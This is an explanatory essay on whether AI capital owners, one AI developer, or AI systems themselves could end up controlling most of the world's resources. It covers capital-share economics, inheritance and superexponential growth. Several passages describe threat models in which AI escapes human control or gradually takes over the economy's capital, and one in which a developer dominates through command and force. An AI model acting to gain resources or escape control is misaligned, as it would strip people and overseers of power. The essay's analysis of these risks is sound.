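# Whether a few AI developers could come to control most of the world's resources, and what that means for their shares

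## What the scenarios claim and what they assume

Some economists, investors and AI researchers think that once machines can do nearly all work, a small group could come to own most of the world's wealth. This group would be the people who own the AI companies at that point, or the chips and robots those companies depend on. On this view, people who hold AI shares today, or their heirs, could one day own galaxies.

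People who make this claim mean it literally. Its best-known statement is *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), by an economist and a podcaster. The essay argues that without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything will eventually belong to those who are richest when AI becomes a true substitute for labour, or to their heirs. In recommending the essay to readers, Patel described the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors as "controlling all the galaxies". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who went on to run an AI hedge fund, spent years telling people at San Francisco dinner parties that he wanted to buy galaxies, according to a Wall Street Journal profile (The Currency, *The connections that turned a precocious teen into the fallen Nostradamus*).

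Many people find this ridiculous. Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, mocks the plan for ignoring the speed of light and emphasizes the near-collapse of Aschenbrenner's fund that July. The fund had peaked at $45 billion in assets. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* recounts that the fund had bought AI stocks with borrowed money and had to sell nearly all its public holdings when prices fell, though Aschenbrenner kept a private stake in Anthropic. The episode is evidence about the risks of leverage. It provides very little evidence about whether investors could come to own galaxies, except that those forced to sell their shares early would lose their claim on any distant gains.

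Ben Thompson also doubts the scenario in *AI and the Human Condition*, his Stratechery reply to Trammell and Patel. He finds it odd that an AI that powerful would stay under human control and under the property law of 2025, and considers an AI that escapes control more realistic. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, regards the scenario as possible but improbable, a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and plenty for everyone. Alexander jokes that the reader will be fine even in that scenario, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, so the worst case is a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

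### The terms

Economists use "capital" to mean everything productive besides labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors, factory equipment or a data centre. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers. Trammell and Patel put it at between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries historically, with a recent rise to as much as 44 percent in American business outside farming. Concentrated ownership makes incomes very unequal only when the thing owned earns a large part of all income. Two private firms grow most of America's carrots, for example, but hardly anyone's place in the income distribution depends on that. If the capital share approached 100 percent, nearly all income would depend on who owned the capital.

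Full automation could push it there. This is a state in which machines can do all work, so production no longer needs human labour. People might still work then, and Trammell and Patel allow that wages might be very high in absolute terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all human work at least as well as people can. AGI alone is not full automation, which also requires many robots, power stations and factories.

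An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to match it. The computing power needed to run an AI system of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, while the stock of chips grew about two and a half times, so the number of systems that developers could run grew about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If those trends hold until AI effort equals human effort, total research effort will then grow at roughly the AI rate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in under ten years. Legislatures and courts would not speed up to match, and a developer a few months ahead of its rivals might be far ahead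 in ability.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the common view that the future depends on alignment alone, with humanity either failing at it and losing control for good, or succeeding and letting the AI solve everything else. One danger they list is a human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best people at almost every task), and a perfectly aligned system would serve that purpose well.

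### Three outcomes

"The AI companies will own everything" can describe three quite different worlds.

In Trammell and Patel's scenario, many owners of AI capital together hold almost everything. They might be founders, employees, funds and early shareholders, spread over many firms, with courts and contracts working much as they do now. The scenario concerns shares of the total, and everyone else could still live well, since even a very small tax on such large fortunes would raise a lot of money. Galaxies come into the discussion because there are so few owners relative to what could be owned. Scott Alexander (2025), in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, points out that there are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the Milky Way, which works out at more than 130 million stars each in this galaxy alone.

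In another scenario, a single developer holds almost everything. Its rivals are too far behind to matter and produce far less than it does. Trammell and Patel touch on this when they cite the researcher Tom Davidson for the possibility that one country's economy could outgrow the rest of the world's combined, and a firm might conceivably do the same.

In another scenario, the AI systems themselves end up with the resources, which could happen without a war. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge assumes a peaceful transition in which humans initially own all the capital, but still doubts that they would keep it in a competitive AI economy. Millidge compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned almost all capital before the Industrial Revolution. The researcher Jan Kulveit raised the same objection in a comment under Trammell and Patel's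 essay, arguing that new kinds of capital would appear quickly, AIs would understand them better than human investors could, and the human share would fall to roughly zero.

The scenarios have very different implications for someone deciding whether to buy shares. If the resources have many owners, shareholders benefit more or less by definition. If one developer rules, they benefit only if it keeps paying people it no longer needs. If the AI systems hold the resources, shares are worthless.

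### Three kinds of control

Legal ownership, command over what the AI systems do, and force usually go together in a company today. Shareholders elect a board, the board appoints managers, the managers tell staff what to do, and if somebody refuses to hand over the keys, a court can send the police. People have little reason to ask which of the three control depends on, but in these scenarios someone can have one without the others.

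Legal ownership is a title that other people recognise. It carries dividends and votes, and it depends on somebody enforcing it.

Control of the AI systems belongs to whoever they obey when instructions conflict. A developer partly sets this out in its model specification, a document that states how its models should behave and guides their training. In early 2025, Alexander wondered whether anyone was asking the US government to check if the AI was instructed in these documents to side with its parent company or with the government, and thought a polite letter from the White House could still settle the matter easily. Ordinary shareholders do not write these documents, so someone could own a tenth of a developer and have no say in what its systems do when instructions conflict.

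When the other two fail, the outcome depends on force. States now hold most of it, through soldiers and police officers who can refuse orders. Trammell and Patel mention the worry that a robotic army would remove this check, because a ruling elite could command it without popular support.

Long-run resource control is lasting power to decide how a large share of energy, matter, land and machines is used. It can rest on legal title, command or force. For ownership to stay spread among many people, legal title must continue to govern both command and force. A single developer could keep control through command and force alone, and might then see its own shareholders as an obstacle.

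### Where the idea comes from

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. The definition does not specify whether the agency is a government, a company or a machine.

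The book *Superintelligence* (2014) described how a project that pulled far enough ahead in AI might gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom also estimated that the matter and energy humanity could eventually reach in space would support at least 10^85 computational operations, or about 10^58 emulated human lives, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 8*.

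The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised an early objection in the online discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that becomes vastly more productive. Even after a thousandfold gain, it would be smaller than the world's militaries, and Christiano thought it far more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to begin taking everyone else's. He made an exception for a sudden change in what counts as valuable. If AI research capacity went quickly from a minor asset to most of what matters, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. A leading developer no longer starts from almost nothing. By July 2026 investors valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion, according to The Currency's *How Wall Street sussed out that Situational Awareness was on the ropes*, though a valuation is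 not a budget.

The essays of 2024 to 2026 are mostly about who would be rich, whereas Bostrom asked who would rule. Rudolf Laine, in an essay that Alexander answered in early 2025, expected people's relative wealth to stop changing. AI would do all work, including founding companies, and everyone would use equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to keep widening, because some people save more than others and the rich have access to better investments. These essays gave rise to a Silicon Valley meme about having only a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass". Alexander observes that the meme mainly troubles people who are already well off.

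### What has to be true

*Dos Capital* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) is probably the most useful reply to Trammell and Patel. It lists the conditions their conclusion needs and marks the ones they left unstated. Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows as "basic math" if all the conditions hold, but thinks the resulting world makes no sense, because the unstated conditions are the least likely to hold. The list comes to six assumptions when extended to cover the other two outcomes.

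1. Machines replace labour. This is less strict than it sounds. Human athletes and musicians can carry on, provided that buyers accept machine-made alternatives to most things and do not shift their spending towards whatever only people can supply.
2. A few firms keep a lead and its profits. History is not encouraging here. Most of the gain from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods the trains carried, as Trammell and Patel note, and Alexander recalls how little the computer and internet revolutions did for IBM and Yahoo.
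3. Humans keep control of AI. Alignment has to work, and it has to go on working. Owners must also be able to make sensible decisions about their property in a world full of minds much better at such decisions than they are.
4. Existing claims are honoured. A share bought in 2026 must still entitle its holder to something after the economy, and perhaps the state, has changed beyond recognition. Whether it would is in sharp dispute. One proposal for making it likelier, which Guive Assadi defends in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), is to give AIs property of their own, so that they too would lose if the system broke down.
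5. Distant resources can be owned. Somebody has to reach them, divide them up, and hold them across distances that take light years or millennia to cross.
6. Governments do not redistribute. Trammell and Patel state this condition openly and would like it to fail. Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments will step in.

The outcomes do not all need the same things.

| Assumption | Many owners hold almost everything | One developer does | AI systems do |
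|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace labour | Needed | Needed, at least for the developer's own production | Needed |
| A few firms keep a lead and its profits | Not needed, unless the owners' wealth is in AI developers' shares | Needed in the extreme form of one firm | Not needed |
| Humans keep control of AI | Needed | Needed | Must fail, suddenly or by degrees |
| Existing claims are honoured | Needed | Needed only for outside shareholders to benefit | Not needed |
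| Distant resources can be owned | Needed only for the galaxies | Possession would do | Possession would do |
| Governments do not redistribute | Needed | Needed: no state may tax the gains away or seize the firm | Not needed |

The assumptions affect one another, so it would be a mistake to give each a separate probability and multiply. A developer with an overwhelming lead satisfies the second assumption but, by Christiano's reasoning, also gives every government a motive to make the sixth false. Alexander suggests that if several developers were instead in a stalemate, nobody could assemble enough power to overthrow the state, so courts would keep enforcing shareholders' claims and voters could still tax them.

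## The view that owners of AI capital will end up with almost everything

Trammell and Patel base their case on a theory they think was wrong about the past. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality grows from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily, or a war or a spendthrift heir breaks up the big fortunes. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor. They also earn higher returns on their savings, because a large fund can hire better managers and choose from more investments. Piketty's example was American university endowments. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest endowments earned unusually high returns, and returns rose with the size of the endowment.

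Most economists accept that the rich save more. They doubt that this is enough to concentrate income, because until now capital has needed workers.

### Why accumulation has corrected itself

Someone who buys an extra machine earns income from it. The purchase also makes machines slightly more plentiful relative to the people who can run them. Every other owner's machines then earn a little less, because an extra machine adds less output when there are fewer workers per machine, and every worker's hour is worth a little more.

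Whether owners gain as a group depends on how fast the return on capital falls as they add more of it. Trammell and Patel compare them to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Any one of them can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks it.

When accumulating capital lowers the capital share in this way, economists call capital and labour gross complements, and when it raises the share, gross substitutes. They are complements if the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, and substitutes if it is above one. This elasticity measures how much firms change their mix of capital and labour when relative prices change. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 2 percent more equipment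 per worker, the elasticity is two.

Many growth models use a formula in which the ratio of capital income to wage income is proportional to capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. Suppose capital earns 35 percent of all income and capital per worker doubles. The capital share falls to 21 percent if the elasticity is one half, and rises to 43 percent if it is two. With an elasticity of two, if capital per worker grew a millionfold instead of doubling, the capital share would reach 99.8 percent.

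The evidence is mostly against Piketty's belief that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour had been above one for centuries. Knoblach and colleagues (2019), whose review Trammell and Patel cite, gathered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies covering 1961 to 2017 and found that, at least in the United States, capital does not easily replace labour. Studies of single firms and industries find the same. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. The capital share has also stayed roughly constant for a very long time, which would be a strange coincidence if capital were productive without labour, but is natural if each is of little use without the other.

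Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which also suggests that labour was the scarce input. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that do the same job, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better, so inventors would concentrate on the robots.

Piketty's evidence for a high elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was thin. In the middle of the twentieth century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, capital's share of income should have risen, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually tightly at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who argues that the anomaly disappears if you leave out housing and account properly for depreciation and prices.

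All these estimates come from economies in which people had to run the machines, so they don't show what happens when nobody has to. Trammell and Patel think this makes the past evidence more alarming, because the more the need for workers has limited capital, the more will change when that need ends.

### What full automation changes

A robot that can do everything a worker does needs no human operator. The thousandth robot can therefore earn about as much as the first, and buying it does not make human workers scarcer. Owners can then keep reinvesting without lowering their returns. Robot factories build more robot factories, capital grows far faster than the human population, and the share of income that goes to owners approaches 100 percent. Trammell and Patel think that steering technology towards kinds that favour workers would not prevent this for long, because as wages rise, so does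 the reward for building machines that replace workers.

Ownership is already very unequal. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would climb to around 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100 percent, because income would be distributed the same way as wealth. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

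But people don't hold the same mix of assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house can't be used to make chips or robots. Much of its price reflects an ageing building or nearness to other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which could hold solar panels.

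Automation would benefit companies much more than houses, and fewer people own companies. The richest 1 percent of American households hold 54 percent of the public shares that households own. The next 9 percent hold 39 percent, and the poorer half hold 1 percent. If everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.9, so the true figure is probably well above that.

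Private firms widen the gap further because young companies often grow fastest before they list on a stock exchange, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own shares in them. Ordinary shareholders get some exposure through public companies such as Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by late 2025. Trammell and Patel think the main reason is the growing importance of secret technology, which large funds can send experts to inspect but small savers cannot. They add that in a very unequal world firms would have even less reason to list, because the savings of everyone but the rich would be too small to justify the effort.

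Trammell sounded less worried about this in a June 2026 interview with Patel. Private firms made up well under 20 percent of the market value of American companies above a very small size, and Trammell expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. AI might also make going public cheaper by doing much of the disclosure work.

If everyone then faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and avoided disasters, inequality would settle at some very high level, which Trammell and Patel illustrate with a Gini coefficient of 0.95. They don't expect it to settle, because neither saving rates nor returns are likely to be equal.

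### Who inherits

Differences in saving matter much more when returns are high. Take two people with $1 million each, both earning 30 percent a year. If one reinvests 90 percent of the return and the other 70 percent, their fortunes grow by 27 and 21 percent a year. After 50 years the first person has about $155 billion and the second about $14 billion, or roughly 11 times as much. After a century the ratio is 126 to 1. If the return were 5 percent, the same habits would leave the first person only 1.6 times as rich as the second after 50 years.

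The saver starts out spending a third as much each year as the heavier spender, but after about 23 years is spending more. Both are extremely rich by any present standard, but the heavier spender's share of total wealth shrinks toward zero.

Gaps in wealth have opened before, and new fortunes have helped to close them, because people with a good idea and little money could overtake the heirs to older fortunes. In a fully automated economy, AI would do the entrepreneur's work, so the gains from new ideas would go to the people who already owned the AI.

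How people invest matters too. Trammell and Patel use the Kelly rule, a formula for how much of one's wealth to risk in order to maximize the average logarithm of wealth. On a logarithmic scale, halving one's money is as bad as doubling it is good, and losing everything is infinitely bad.

If a bet pays even money and wins 60 percent of the time, a bettor following the Kelly rule stakes 20 percent of their wealth each round, and that wealth typically grows by about 2 percent a round. A more cautious bettor who stakes 5 percent typically gains 0.9 percent a round. One who stakes half typically loses more than 3 percent a round, even though every bet is favourable, because recovering from a 50 percent loss requires a 100 percent gain. Staking everything gives the highest average outcome, but only because a tiny chance of an enormous fortune raises the average, and nearly everyone who tries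 it ends with nothing.

After 500 rounds the Kelly bettor will typically have about 300 times as much as the cautious one. Trammell and Patel rely on a long-run version of this result. It assumes that everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, and that at least some people invest roughly by the Kelly rule. The chance that those people own at least 99 percent of the world's wealth, or any other share short of all of it, then approaches certainty over time. The theorem doesn't show how long this would take, or that the rule is wise for anyone who cares about something besides ending up with the largest share.

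Whether a fortune lasts also depends on the heirs. Today a family that squanders its money can work its way back up over a generation or two. That would be impossible without wages, so Trammell and Patel expect rich families to make more use of trusts that release money slowly. AI agents may be easier than people to bind to a fixed policy, which would make these trusts stricter. Charitable foundations could also keep growing. American law makes them spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow the growth of a foundation earning many times that percentage.

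The people who end up with almost everything in this model therefore start out rich, save nearly all of their money, take roughly the Kelly amount of risk and can commit their heirs to do the same. Anyone who starts with less has to take more risk to have a chance of catching up, and Trammell and Patel warn that such a person will probably go bust. Aschenbrenner's fund, which invested borrowed money, was a fair example.

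By these standards, the ideal heir might be an AI that could own property. It might wait indefinitely, never splurge, and follow the formula exactly. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz finds it funny that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts as a growing class of owner but leave out AIs.

Poor countries would face the same problem as poor families. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest because they had plenty of workers who became much more productive once they had modern equipment. Full automation would remove that advantage. Oil or minerals would not make up for it soon, since natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income. Trammell and Patel say that, to a first approximation, each country's income per person relative to other countries would stay in proportion to the capital it started with.

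### A frozen aristocracy

Rudolf Laine had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024), by considering what money can buy. At present, money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year Blue Origin started. SpaceX started two years later and had much less money for most of its history, but it got far ahead of Blue Origin. Rich backers often can't tell who is good, and the best people tend to care more about their own projects than about pay.

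AI would change this because people can copy it. If one AI system became a brilliant researcher, anyone with enough chips could run thousands of copies on whatever problem they chose. A venture capital fund could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without finding any founders. Money would therefore buy results more reliably than ever, and people without it would lose most of the ways outsiders have risen. Laine thinks politics might be the least affected, since most people will probably want human politicians. In the best case, the world would resemble "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where a person's standing would depend on family ties, such as having an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

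Laine worries less about inequality than about states losing their selfish reason to educate people and let them prosper. Since the Industrial Revolution, a strong state has needed skilled workers, but that need would disappear along with the jobs. Charity alone might still end poverty. Laine calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad, the gifts could provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth once that wealth had doubled 16 times. This would take only a few years if the economy doubled every few months.

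Even if equally good AI advice gave everyone the same return, the ranking of fortunes would stay fixed only if everyone also saved the same fraction. In an example from Scott Alexander's reply, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, investments grow a thousandfold in the first year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all is waiting for the next $50,000. The largest gaps that people notice might then be between the thrifty and everyone else, or between generations, since people alive at the start could have earned compound returns for a thousand years by the time their youngest descendants receive a first payment.

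Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt that a frozen aristocracy will form. One is that large families split fortunes: if each heir has four children, a fortune is split 64 ways after three generations. Alexander doesn't put much weight on this, because some rich families would choose not to divide their fortunes and would stay at the top. People might also run out of things to buy, apart from land on Earth and old artworks, or move into virtual worlds where a basic income buys anything they like. These possibilities are good reasons for people at the bottom to mind inequality less, but they don't change the forecast of who owns what.

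### Whether labour's share has to vanish

The most careful economic objection, Brian Albrecht's reply to Trammell and Patel in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), accepts much of the mechanism but questions how far it goes. Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make machines a better substitute for workers and that the capital share will rise, but it might stop at 50, 60 or 70 percent. That would be an enormous change, yet wages would still be a substantial part of income, and owners of capital would have much less than everything.

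Albrecht argues that capital's share can reach 100 percent only if machines become perfect substitutes for people, with no task left at which humans have a comparative advantage, or if capital grows without limit relative to labour. The second condition is hard to meet because investors build new machines only while the return covers the machines' loss of value plus some reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. AI hardware could lose around 30 percent of its value each year, mostly because better hardware keeps arriving. A new machine would then have to earn about 33 percent a year, even when the world already had a trillion like it.

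That figure is probably too high for a permanent hurdle. When a better chip comes out, the old one loses value but can still do as many calculations as before, so obsolescence hurts its owner without shrinking the world's stock of machines. Obsolescence would also end if hardware stopped improving, and the hurdle would then drop to physical wear, which Albrecht puts at perhaps 5 percent a year, plus the reward for waiting.

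For owners of AI capital to end up with almost everything, returns still have to stay above some minimum however much capital accumulates, and shortages of land, energy or materials might push them below it. Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to natural resources to rise towards 100 percent eventually, once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Almost all income would then still go to owners, but to those who own land, sunlight and matter. People who owned only machines would have to buy some of these resources in time to share in that income.

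#### Physical work

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that the need for physical work limits the gains from AI. They divide the economy into tasks that can be done remotely and tasks that require physical presence. AI may produce better teaching materials, for instance, but pupils still need a classroom and somebody to run it. They take the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of output from research on capital and labour in manufacturing. It is below one, which means that one kind cannot easily replace the other. Each addition to the world's stock of intelligence therefore raises output by less than the one before, however fast AI improves.

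In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, automating the remote tasks first raises wages, because everyone becomes more productive, and later lowers them, as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. Marinescu estimates that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks, according to Business Insider's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*. The path of wages depends on the assumptions. When Kording and Marinescu let the stock of AI capital double every six months, wages rose throughout automation and then levelled off.

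This bottleneck helps workers only as long as robots remain much worse than people at physical work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) starts from nearly the same assumption, that thinking and physical equipment are complements, and reaches Trammell and Patel's conclusion. In its model, AI eventually supplies all the thinking that production needs. Physical capital, including computer hardware and robots, is then the slowest-growing input, and its share of income rises towards 100 percent.

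Since all the shares of income have to add up to 100 percent, very little would be left for AI software. If Growiec and colleagues are right, what an AI developer owns matters a great deal to its shareholders. A firm with its own data centres and robots could end up with a large part of world income. A firm that owned only models and rented the machines they ran on could end up with almost none, even though owners of AI capital as a group received almost all of it.

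#### Human services

Another possible limit is that people like dealing with people. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, described one experiment in the June 2026 interview with Patel. Participants offered real money for art prints, and they offered much more for a one-off print by a human artist than for one by an AI. When they learned that there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but the same amount for the AI print. Imas takes this to mean that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. Patients might likewise pay for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis after machines have done everything else.

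If people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted, they would spend their extra income on such services. The value of each additional machine-made good might then fall faster than the quantity rose. In computing, for example, the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been shrinking. Trammell conceded in the interview that the effect of full automation on the overall capital share is ambiguous, a much weaker claim than the essay's statement that the share "will rise to 1".

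Trammell still expects almost all income to go to the owners of capital, because new machine-made goods keep appearing. A Mongolian economist imagining great wealth in 1400 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people bought new kinds of goods as they grew richer, and singers still earn a negligible share of income.

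A rich person who tires of machine-made goods will spend money on dancers and tutors, while one who wants to explore the universe or spread a religion can always use more machines, and so keeps reinvesting. The reinvestor's fortune grows faster and eventually makes up most of the wealth, so the capital share of the whole economy becomes the capital share of that person's spending. Imas objected that tycoons have tended to spend their money on philanthropy, such as building libraries, and that they eventually die. Patel was not sure that future tycoons would die. It is uncomfortable to base a forecast on the tastes of a few very unusual people, but a handful of them would be enough, and some of today's richest people already seem to fit the description.

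### What the data show so far

Workers' share of output in the United States was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts it at 63.9 percent in early 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) series shows that the share fell in four of the five quarters to September 2026.

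This fall in the labour share matches what Trammell and Patel predict for the future, but it is weak evidence for their mechanism. The fall began decades ago, and Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes it to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, and more recently to automation and perhaps AI. Imas mentioned research finding that the share has not fallen at all if the accounting rules are kept constant. Even if the official figures are right, at the average pace since 2000 the labour share would take well over a century to reach zero. However, a 2025 study by Minniti and colleagues, which Growiec and colleagues cite, found that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions.

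Pay is still rising, but more slowly than output. The Tribune reports that real hourly compensation in the United States grew by 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by 2.1 percent. Imas said in June that any effect of AI on jobs was hard to see, except possibly among junior software developers, whose numbers were growing a little more slowly than before.

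Growiec and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu among those who have found AI's economic effects disappointing so far, outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. Their own explanation is that firms adopt new technology slowly and need time to reorganise around it. Low estimates like Acemoglu's are a reason to doubt that the transition is close, but they are little help in predicting what would follow it, because they are based on AI that still works alongside people.

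A more direct test is whether capital has begun to reproduce itself. If it had, growth should be speeding up, because each improvement in technology would let machines multiply faster. American productivity growth has risen, though far from explosively, from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.2 percent a year since late 2019.

The price of computing is a more suggestive sign. Patel noted in June that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used in AI, cost more than it had three years earlier, although better chips had come out and the world had far more computing power. For the moment, people are finding new uses for computing faster than manufacturers can supply it, so the added supply has not made it cheap.

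People still do much of the work of making computers. Trammell suggests adding up the income that goes to capital and to labour at every stage of a product's supply chain, including making the machines used to produce it. For American computers and electronics, capital's share is about 50 percent and has been very stable. If machines could build more machines without human help, it would be close to 100 percent.

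## The view that one developer could outgrow the rest of the world

Trammell and Patel's argument works whether the owners of AI capital hold shares in one company or in thousands. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that, according to people he trusted, Dario Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*). Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing power, but that this is very different from saying only one or a few companies will exist.

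A second-hand remark that Anthropic denies is poor evidence of what the company believes, but the idea has a more careful version. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the Oxford institute Forethought asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly everything without attacking anyone. In an appendix, he asks the same about a single company. He calls the piece speculative and holds its conclusions lightly.

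### Why a lead might widen by itself

In recent history countries have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one. If both grow by 3 percent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Superexponential growth is growth whose rate rises as the economy gets larger. A simple model of it is

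dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is output, a sets the overall speed, and b measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, economies of every size grow at the same rate and their shares of the total stay fixed. If b is above zero, the larger economy grows faster and its share keeps rising.

Davidson's illustration uses b = 1, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output at time t is then Y₀/(1 − aY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output. The formula gives infinite output at time 1/(aY₀). No real economy could produce infinite output, so the model must fail before then.

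Suppose two economies that do not trade start with 60 and 40 percent of world output. If the larger one initially grows by 3 percent a year, the smaller one initially grows by 2 percent, and the larger one's output would reach infinity after about 33 years.

| Part of the time to the leader's blow-up | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
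| Start | 60 | 40 | 3% a year | 60% |
| 50% (year 17) | 120 | 60 | 6% | 67% |
| 90% (year 30) | 600 | 100 | 30% | 86% |
| 99% (year 33) | 6,000 | 118 | 300% | 98% |

Most of the divergence comes at the end. After 17 years the leader has gained only seven percentage points, which might not alarm anyone. The follower also grows, almost tripling its output.

A lead can widen greatly even if growth never approaches infinity. Davidson considers two economies on the same path, one of them 50 percent larger. At 3 percent growth, the larger is about 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead as growth accelerates. If growth levels off at one doubling every two years and stays there for 14 years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. If technology then reached its limits, the follower would catch up, unless the leader had taken the resources of space in the meantime.

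A much smaller lead might be enough to dominate a rival. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and William MacAskill, suggests that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

### Whether growth would keep accelerating

Robots alone would not make b positive. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that twice as many robots with twice as many factories would produce about twice as much, so growth would be far faster than today but still exponential. It would keep accelerating only if a larger robot workforce also invented more, making each robot more productive.

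In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses American government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. With no improvement on the production methods of 2017, it could double its output about once a year. At that rate, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival, but the ratio would stay at four once the rival started growing at the same rate.

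Davidson's argument therefore depends on research, and new ideas tend to get harder to find. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together outweigh that difficulty: better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output funds more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of tasks elsewhere makes growth go to infinity within six years. Automation also produces explosive growth in the model in Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), but the last tasks done by people disappear very slowly.

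History can support either side. 80,000 Hours reports that growth was close to zero before agriculture, perhaps 0.1 percent a year after it, and above 1 percent from the Industrial Revolution on. This acceleration looks like a positive b, but growth has been steady for the past hundred years. 80,000 Hours says this is because population stopped growing in line with output, and that AI workers would restore that link. This is plausible, but it means the best-measured century offers no direct example of the growth Davidson's argument depends on.

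### What a leading country would need

In the worked example, each economy's growth depends only on its own output. If countries trade freely, growth depends instead on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading while all the others continued, they would outgrow it. With b = 1, the American share would fall below 5 percent by the time 90 percent of the period before the others' blow-up had passed.

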